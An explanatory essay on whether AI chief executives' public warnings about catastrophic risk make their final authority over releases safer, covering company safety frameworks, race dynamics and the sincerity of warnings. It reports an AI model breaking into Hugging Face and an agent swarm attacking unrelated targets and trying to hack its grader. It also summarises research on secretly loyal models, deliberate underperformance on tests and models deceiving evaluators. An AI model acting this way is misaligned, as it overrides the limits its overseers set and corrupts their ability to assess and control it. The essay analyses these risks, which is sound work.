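# Whether a chief executive's stated belief in AI catastrophic risk makes final authority safer

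## The argument and the people it is about

Several current and former heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, led it for most of its history and now chairs it. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Their warnings concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or an illegitimate seizure of power.

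At the same companies, the chief executive often has final authority, which is the power to make the last decision inside the company after hearing any advice. When tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the person with final authority decides whether to go on training it, let staff use it or sell access to it. The natural view that this power is safer with someone who takes the danger seriously combines several claims, and any of them can be false even if the others are true.

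### Safety frameworks and who decides

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that first version tied levels of capability to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

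Under a commitment of that kind, work stops if the model crosses the line and the safeguards are not ready, whatever the chief executive thinks at the time. Someone must still judge whether the model has crossed the line and whether the safeguards are good enough. More has depended on that judgement since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) lists plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to commit to alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. In the recommendations, it has largely replaced fixed safety levels with a demand for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, so someone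 must judge whether the argument is strong enough.

Every three to six months Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report on what the company's models can do, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who looks after the policy. Those two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members choose directors and have no financial stake in the company.

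On paper two people decide, but the officer is a member of staff, and nothing in the policy's governance section would stop a chief executive from replacing one who disagreed. The chief executive cannot rewrite the policy alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic makes one exception. Sometimes the case for going ahead is that the model is dangerous but adds little risk, because rivals' models already pose much the same danger. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. It is close to the replacement argument that if we do not build the technology, someone less careful will, so our building it lowers the risk. Where such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic therefore requires outside consent at the point where a worried chief executive could most easily talk himself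 into proceeding. How often the exception applies depends on what counts as a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy. Since April 2026, according to the list of versions in Anthropic (2026), the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers give an opinion but cannot block a release.

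OpenAI gives final authority to fewer people. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, then makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The company may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but it would need no extra approval of the kind Anthropic requires.

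OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. In its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised that the board's Safety and Security Committee would be briefed on the safety tests for major releases and, together with the full board, could delay a launch. This is a real check, but it is weaker than a rule requiring the board's consent, because a release goes ahead unless the board acts.

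The wording may not last. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its forthcoming model Astra had come near the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the existing text, naming Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to meet that threshold. No replacement seems to have appeared since. New legal duties have not changed who decides on deployment either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides. When it released the new document, OpenAI (2026)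 called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### What the leaders have said

A leader's stated belief is what the leader says publicly about the risk, as distinct from what the leader privately thinks or does. These are the statements that people most often have in mind when they call a chief executive worried:

- February 2015: Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later.
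- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence holding that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others.
- March 2024: Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 percent. In February 2025, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he spoke of a 20 percent chance of annihilation.
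- September 2025: Amodei, at an event held by the news outlet Axios, gave a 25 percent chance that things go really badly.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its most advanced models. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, set out the day hour by hour.

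The percentages do not measure the same thing. Musk was talking about the end of humanity, while "really badly" could include much less severe outcomes, and neither figure came with a calculation. The statements also differ in how much they commit the speaker to. Signing the 2023 sentence obliged nobody to do anything. The 2026 endorsements did concern the companies' own speed, though Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Musk's endorsement surprised people because, as Berkowitz noted, he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He had, however, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

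Others play the risk down. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, said in 2017 that spreading doomsday scenarios about AI was pretty irresponsible. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, called the worry about existential risk nonsense in 2024. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Of the three, only Zuckerberg has final authority at a company that builds leading models, so he is the nearest real case of an unworried leader, meaning a chief executive who publicly plays catastrophic risk down. A worried leader is one who publicly calls it grave, and both labels describe only what leaders say.

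### The argument in six premises

The argument that final authority is safer with this chief executive because they have called AI dangerous depends on all of the following.

1. The leader's belief covers the decisions the leader will face. Somebody can fear a future superintelligence and see nothing alarming in the particular model awaiting release. They can also fear misuse by terrorists and give little thought to a model that escapes its developers' control, or the other way round.

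2. The public statement is sincere. Warnings can attract staff and favourable regulation, so a leader might issue them without believing them. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, raised this suspicion on the evening of the September 2026 endorsements. As Berkowitz reported, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

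3. The belief holds up against self-interest. Even an honest person is open to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one has reason to want, usually without noticing. The reasons to want a reassuring conclusion are large. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs after the Hugging Face breach adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need, Constantin reported, and the company also put its largest run on hold.

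4. The route to the job does not favour people biased towards building. This is a worry about a selection effect, a pattern produced by who ends up in a group and not by what happens to them there. People who conclude that nobody should build the technology rarely found companies to build it, and some who reach that conclusion on the inside leave. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, went public in September 2026 with a warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, described the choice such insiders face in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, as one between "exit" and "voice". If the most alarmed tend to choose exit, those still in the running for chief executive are a filtered group.

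5. Conduct follows belief. A leader may be sincere, clear-eyed about the money and still do roughly what an unworried leader would do, because competitors leave little room. Umoh pointed out that the limits Amodei proposed depend on coordination across the industry, with no promise that Anthropic would act alone.

6. One such person deciding is safer than the alternative.

None of the six concerns skill, which is a gap. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A chief executive who was deeply afraid of AI could have made the same mistake. Sincerity, competence and fitness to decide alone are separate qualities, and a good record on one is weak evidence of the others.

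The argument can have some force even if its premises are only partly true. If a leader's fear only partly survives self-interest and shapes only some decisions, it may still make those decisions a little more careful. Whether that is enough depends on the alternative, which the sixth premise leaves open.

### Safer than what?

"The alternative" could mean an unworried leader with the same power, or it could mean divided authority, in which a risky step needs the consent of someone the chief executive cannot overrule or dismiss. People who defend a worried chief executive often have the first comparison in mind, and people who object to one person holding such power have the second, so they can argue for a long time without addressing the same question. Several of the leaders themselves have addressed the second comparison by saying that no single person should be trusted with such decisions.

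A calculation shows how the two questions differ. Suppose that out of every hundred dangerous steps a company might take, a worried leader deciding alone would let 20 through and an unworried leader would let 50 through, so the worried leader is the better sole judge. If someone else has a veto and catches half of what the leader lets through, the worried leader's company takes 10 dangerous steps and the unworried leader's takes 25. In general, if a leader stops a share *c* of dangerous steps and the veto-holder stops a share *d* of the rest, the share that gets through is (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*), which can never exceed 1 − *c*, the share the leader alone would let through. If the veto-holder catches 70 percent, the unworried leader's company takes only 15 dangerous steps, fewer than the 20 the worried leader's company takes without a veto.

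The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out everything that might count against divided authority. A veto-holder will sometimes block steps that would have reduced the risk, such as releasing a tool that defends against cyberattacks. A leader who knows that someone else will check may check less carefully, which lowers *c*. A veto-holder with the same training, friends and company shares as the leader may have the same blind spots, which lowers *d*. In real companies, the people who can withhold consent can often also dismiss the chief executive, so a board impatient for revenue might remove a cautious one. Anyone who thinks a worried leader should decide alone has to show that drawbacks like these outweigh the benefit of catching dangerous steps, which can't be shown by arguing that the leader is better than Zuckerberg or anyone else with the same power.

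Conversely, even if divided authority were proven safer, the leader's beliefs would still matter, because the leader would run the company, choose which projects reach the veto-holder and supply most of the information the veto-holder sees. In the invented example, the worried leader's company remains safer than the other after both companies add a veto-holder.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI leaves decisions entirely to one person. Anthropic's chief executive needs outside consent when the case for proceeding relies on what rivals are doing, and otherwise decides with an employee. OpenAI's chief executive needs no consent in advance, but his decisions can be reversed afterwards. Reversal is less useful for some steps than for others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose files a thief has copied.

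## What leaders who call AI dangerous believe

A leader's fear of AI can improve a decision about a model only if the leader fears that particular model. Public warnings are rarely that specific. The sentence that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in 2023 is about AI in general, and when Amodei and Musk gave percentages, they did not say whose system would do the damage. These statements are consistent with at least four different beliefs.

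A leader may think that very powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it, that rivals' models are dangerous because the rivals are careless or answer to an authoritarian government, or that the company's own next model is dangerous. A leader may also think that delay is dangerous, because every month without better AI means deaths that new medicines would have prevented, or gives a worse developer time to catch up.

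If the tests on a new model are unclear and the safety staff ask for two more months, a leader who fears the company's own model has a reason to agree. A leader who fears rivals or delay has a reason to refuse, which grows with the fear. One who thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands could go either way, depending on whether the danger begins with this model or with one several generations later. Only the belief about the company's own next model is directly about the release. The others matter more for lobbying, treaties and research budgets, and some can make a worried leader release sooner than an unworried one who feels no urgency.

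Real leaders hold a mixture of these beliefs. Amodei (2026) expressed all four in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that the other chief executives endorsed. He feared that AI systems that help build their successors could outrun people's ability to control them. He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he recalled that his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, and argued that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. The acknowledgement about Anthropic's own systems should weigh most when Anthropic next decides on a release.

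### The replacement argument

Fear of AI and the decision to build it fit together through the replacement argument, which has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the leading developer is.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would lead in its absence.
4. By joining in, the company does not create more danger than its care removes.

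If all four hold, a company that fears AI should build it and try to be at the frontier. Anthropic makes this case in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have. It argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet". The passage covers the first three steps but does not address whether Anthropic's own presence makes the field more dangerous.

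Musk has offered a less complete version of this argument. In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Musk thought the outcome would most likely be good, but in those remarks he gave no reason to think that his taking part would make it better. The inevitability of AI is a reason not to feel guilty about building it, but an argument that taking part makes AI safer needs the other steps too.

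A leader's fear of AI catastrophe can be a reason to join the race or to stay out, depending on how much joining speeds up everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if rivals lead and 20 percent if the leader's own company does. Joining lowers the risk by five points, so the leader will race because of the worry. But if the entry of another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, and the hurry adds six points, the risk is 26 percent if the company joins and leads and 25 percent if it stays out. The same fear is now a reason to stay out, even though the company is still more careful than its rivals.

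More generally, let *r* be the risk if rivals lead, *q* the risk if the leader's company does, and *a* the risk that the company adds by racing. Racing lowers the total risk only if *r* − *q* > *a*. This assumes that the company will lead if it races. If it has only a probability *p* of leading, the condition becomes *p*(*r* − *q*) > *a*. With one chance in three, the expected reduction in the example shrinks from five points to about 1.7, so a much smaller added risk would cancel it.

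The reasoning can also go wrong when several worried leaders use it. Suppose three companies decide in turn whether to enter. Each thinks the risk would be 20 percent with itself in front and 25 percent with anyone else, each is sure it would take the lead, and each adds two points by entering. The first enters because it expects to lower the risk from 25 percent to 22. The second expects to lower it from 27 to 24, and the third from 29 to 26. Each expects to cut the risk by three points, yet after all three enter, the risk has risen from 25 percent to 26, even if the third is right about itself and stays ahead. If another company leads, the risk is 31 percent by the third company's own estimate. The companies also cannot all be right that they are the careful one, and the one that most overrates itself is the most likely to enter, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse.

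In July 2026, people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for a slowdown, acknowledging that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Altman told reporters that week that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with White House officials.

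Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI at the organisation AI Impacts, doubts that the trap is that tight. She wrote in Time in 2023 that someone can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be the losing move even for a selfish player. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob.

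Grace listed the factors that determine whether racing is worthwhile: how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and how the others respond. A leader who relies on the replacement argument needs a view on all of these. A public warning usually conveys the overall size of the danger, which is not on her list. Someone who puts the danger at 25 percent and someone who puts it at 2 percent may agree or disagree about every item.

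Grace later added, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), that people often take the existence of a race as proof that racing is worthwhile. She compared this to rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the contents first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Her point counts against the claim that AI is coming regardless. If every leader assumes the others are committed to racing, none will try very hard to arrange a halt, and the claim becomes true partly because they believe it.

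### The race to the top

Amodei's account of Anthropic's purpose does not depend on the company reaching powerful AI first. His strategy, which he calls the race to the top, is to lead the field so that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains how this should work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Careful practices attract good staff, which pushes competitors to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice.

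In the replacement argument, risk falls because a careful company leads instead of a careless one. In the race to the top, it falls because the careless company becomes more careful, which can happen even if Anthropic never leads. If Anthropic's example lowers the risk under its rivals from 25 percent to 22, and Anthropic has a one in three chance of leading, the average risk is about 21.3 percent. That is 3.7 points lower, compared with 1.7 under the replacement argument alone. A company that does influence its rivals can therefore justify adding more speed to the race than one that only hopes to beat them, though in this example the added speed must still raise the risk by less than six points.

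In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and that the other companies followed within months. He also said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race.

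The blogger Philipp Dubach pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Amodei's story about the recruits is better evidence of influence because it describes how the influence worked, but it also supports his own strategy. By his account, Anthropic gave something up by delaying Claude, which makes the delay hard to dismiss as talk. The delay did not prevent the race, which began with another company's product. A defender of the replacement argument can fairly cite that as a sign that AI was coming regardless. It also suggests that a company's written policies spread more easily than its restraint.

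Amodei wrote in the November essay that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. He concedes many mistakes but thinks that Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall. That claim can only be checked against what the company has done under commercial pressure.

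The tension appears again in each release decision. Anthropic has a reason to release a strong model quickly, to keep its influence over rivals, but also a reason to wait, to set them an example. So even a leader who fully believes in the race to the top may not know which to do.

### What would make a worried leader stop

In the November essay, Amodei also wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a promise about Anthropic's own models, so it is more relevant to final authority than any percentage estimate of risk. Its value depends on what evidence could lead Anthropic to stop.

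In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic described a range of possible worlds. In the optimistic ones, existing safety techniques are already nearly good enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. In a pessimistic world, Anthropic saw its job as gathering evidence that safety techniques fail and sounding the alarm. In a slightly less hopeless case, it might put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". The main sign of a pessimistic world would be that the techniques kept failing.

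Anthropic pointed out that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A system able to deceive its developers could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so years of reassuring results would not settle which scenario is true. The company therefore said that it should assume the worst might be true unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

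The 2023 rule sets a stricter default than Amodei's promise because it makes unclear evidence a reason for caution. Under the promise, the company continues until its leaders believe that safe AI is impossible. Unclear evidence will rarely persuade them of that, since the failure of one technique doesn't rule out others that haven't been invented yet. Safe AI could also be possible in principle while the model awaiting release is unsafe, and the chief executive has to decide about that model. Anthropic's current policy is closer to the 2023 rule because it calls for a strong safety argument, but only as a non-binding recommendation.

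Evidence has changed Amodei's mind about how fast AI should be developed. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By September 2026 he wanted one, for two reasons given in his first pacing essay. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

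This counts in his favour as a judge, since he changed course even though doing so could cost his company money. It also suggests how high the bar for stopping is. He described a near miss in those terms and proposed that everyone slow down, but the only step Anthropic took alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In November he still said that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons were the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, the benefits of AI, and his confidence that it can be safe. Even if that confidence weakened, the other two reasons would remain, and both amount to a belief that delay is dangerous.

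OpenAI has similarly tolerated open safety questions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company announced it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of AI that helps build its successors. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that a still more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

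### Whether anyone can be careful enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks the weak point of Amodei's position is its confidence in good management. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that Amodei has to believe excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify the race to the top. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

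Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. His objection concerns future systems. He wrote that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races. That is a bad trade-off if the "top" Anthropic has reached is still far from adequate, especially as Amodei concedes that the race to the top works for a company in second place.

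In terms of the worked example, Mowshowitz doubts that the gap between *r* and *q* outweighs the downsides of joining the race. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is hardly any gap. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that they do not believe any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and they call even the more cautious companies reckless. If the risk is 95 percent with a careless developer and 94 percent with a careful one, a worried leader who joins the race removes one point of risk by being careful but may add several by joining.

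Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the leaders' own figures. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Their essay on the race compares this with the target bridge engineers generally set, which is less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over fifty years. Engineers can set such a target because they have built thousands of bridges. A first-time builder who offers "20 percent" is guessing, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their experience of large projects such guesses tend to be too low.

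The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who finds 20 percent reassuring, but it does not show that the true figure is near 100. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on argument rather than a record of failures. Their claim is about superintelligence, so a chief executive who fully accepted it would still have to judge whether the next model is a superintelligence or an ordinary product.

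The usual reply to both criticisms is that if the worried leaders withdrew, they would leave the field to leaders who aren't worried. This is a strong argument, because a company's rivals would remain after it closed, and its researchers, customers and computing power could go to them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* gives a further reason to stay: some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, so safety researchers who work with much weaker models might never encounter them.

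The reply is strongest against the claim that worried people should never have founded AI companies. It is a much weaker defence of a particular release, because a company can hold back one model for two months without leaving the field to anyone. It also does not show that a company has to lead. According to the same 2023 document, Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. A company that does this can study dangerous systems while adding less to the race. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, writing that a company that thinks others have forced it to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Leaders who ask governments to pace the industry have gone some way towards this, but have not asked for an end to the race.

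### Fear of AI and fear of concentrated power

Leaders warn that an AI system may escape human control, that a terrorist or hostile state may misuse one, and that a small group, which could include the people who run an AI company, may use AI to seize power illegitimately. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Free Systems, distinguishes the fear that AI itself becomes the dictator from the fears that a government or the person who controls a company does. As an example of the last fear, it cites the worry that controlling the company that controlled human-level AI would let Musk become a dictator "if he chose to". Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

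Leaders speak less readily about the danger their own companies pose. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to say (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). When he summarised the risks in September, he listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. He did not present the list as complete, but the essay did not mention that he also counted companies like his among the dangers.

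Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a chief executive could become the threat. Until now, anyone trying to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI that replaces those people removes this check. The report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It identifies three things that would help them: AI workers loyal to one person, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful models.

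A chief executive could replace human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Few human staff would be left to notice. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor. A government or an army could eventually buy later generations, which would pass its security checks because the company's best systems would be better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' systems are at finding one. The chief executive might also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly in tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

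No one has attempted this, and the report relies on reasoning and invented scenarios, not evidence about any living executive. Its view in April 2025 was that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, and it tied most of the danger to AI that could do AI research by itself. That condition is now much closer, since Amodei says recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry.

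A chief executive's fear of AI gives little protection against an AI-enabled coup and can even increase the risk of one. The usual remedy for loss of control is to make AI reliably do what its developers intend, which also makes it more useful to a developer who intends a coup. The usual remedy for misuse is to keep the strongest models from the public and most employees, which leaves only a few people with access. Forethought points out that these restrictions may not apply to chief executives, who could demand full, unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive.

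In one of the report's fictional scenarios, the head of a government AI project fears that military officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has every future system made secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the project head uses robots to surround the White House and promises a more rational government. He has applied the replacement argument to power, reasoning that someone will control this technology and the others are less responsible, so it had better be him. The more a leader fears what others would do with AI, the more persuasive that reasoning becomes.

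Anthropic has tried to write a safeguard into its models. In a passage of Claude's constitution quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the company instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Few corporate rules name the company as a possible culprit. But Anthropic also writes the constitution and trains the model, so somebody with enough control over training could remove the rule or build in an exception. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, security that holds against senior executives as well as outside thieves, and access to the most powerful systems for several independent groups. A chief executive who feared only runaway AI or terrorists would have little reason to accept the last two, because both would limit their own power.

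## Whether public warnings show sincere belief

A chief executive's warnings can make final authority safer only if the chief executive believes them. Many people doubt that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their own warnings, or think their sincerity hardly matters because the warnings bring such large benefits. These critics have several different benefits in mind, and evidence against one may not rule out the others.

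### What a leader could gain by warning

A warning that a product could destroy humanity may work as an advertisement, because it implies that the product is very powerful, and investors and customers like powerful products. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that sceptics see the industry's talk of danger as part of a push to make its products seem all-powerful.

A warning may also lead to regulation that suits the company. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it, usually to the benefit of its largest firms. If a law required safety tests costing, say, $20 million per model, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to give up. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"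 and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Vice President JD Vance had suggested that February that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The third possible gain is public favour. In a late September 2026 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts, analysts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want the public's goodwill and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics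 team, said that talk of extinction also draws attention away from existing harms, such as military AI systems that kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, combined all three suspicions in Hürriyet Daily News' version of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). He thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the share sales and the elections. He expected the largest companies to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals and give safety as the reason.

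Sacks went further that month, when he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or campaign of psychological manipulation, tied to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He also suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had set off the alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Yet he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). People who panic believe in the danger. Someone could still have started the panic deliberately, so both of Sacks's claims could be true, but evidence that the fear is exaggerated does not show that anyone is faking it.

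Much of the case against the leaders shows only that their warnings benefit them, which is compatible with the leaders believing every word. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei wants governments to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf saw this as a bid for an advantage over rivals, and the rules would give Anthropic one. But a leader who sincerely thought the tests were vital would also adopt them and ask for everyone else to do the same. The pattern fits either motive, so we can't use it to choose between them.

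### Evidence that the leaders mean it

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee it is "demonstrably false" that fear of AI is a corporate publicity stunt. He said the concerns go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (testimony on openparliament.ca). In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against scaling up AI systems.

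This shows that nobody invented the worry to sell chatbots, but not that a particular chief executive shares it, since people can hear an argument early and use it later without believing it. Altman's 2015 blog post is better evidence about Altman, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell. But if he was already thinking of founding a lab that promised to be careful, warning of the danger would have been useful to him even then.

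If warnings were good for business, the richest technology companies should also be issuing them. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely found, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, that Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly said AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question.

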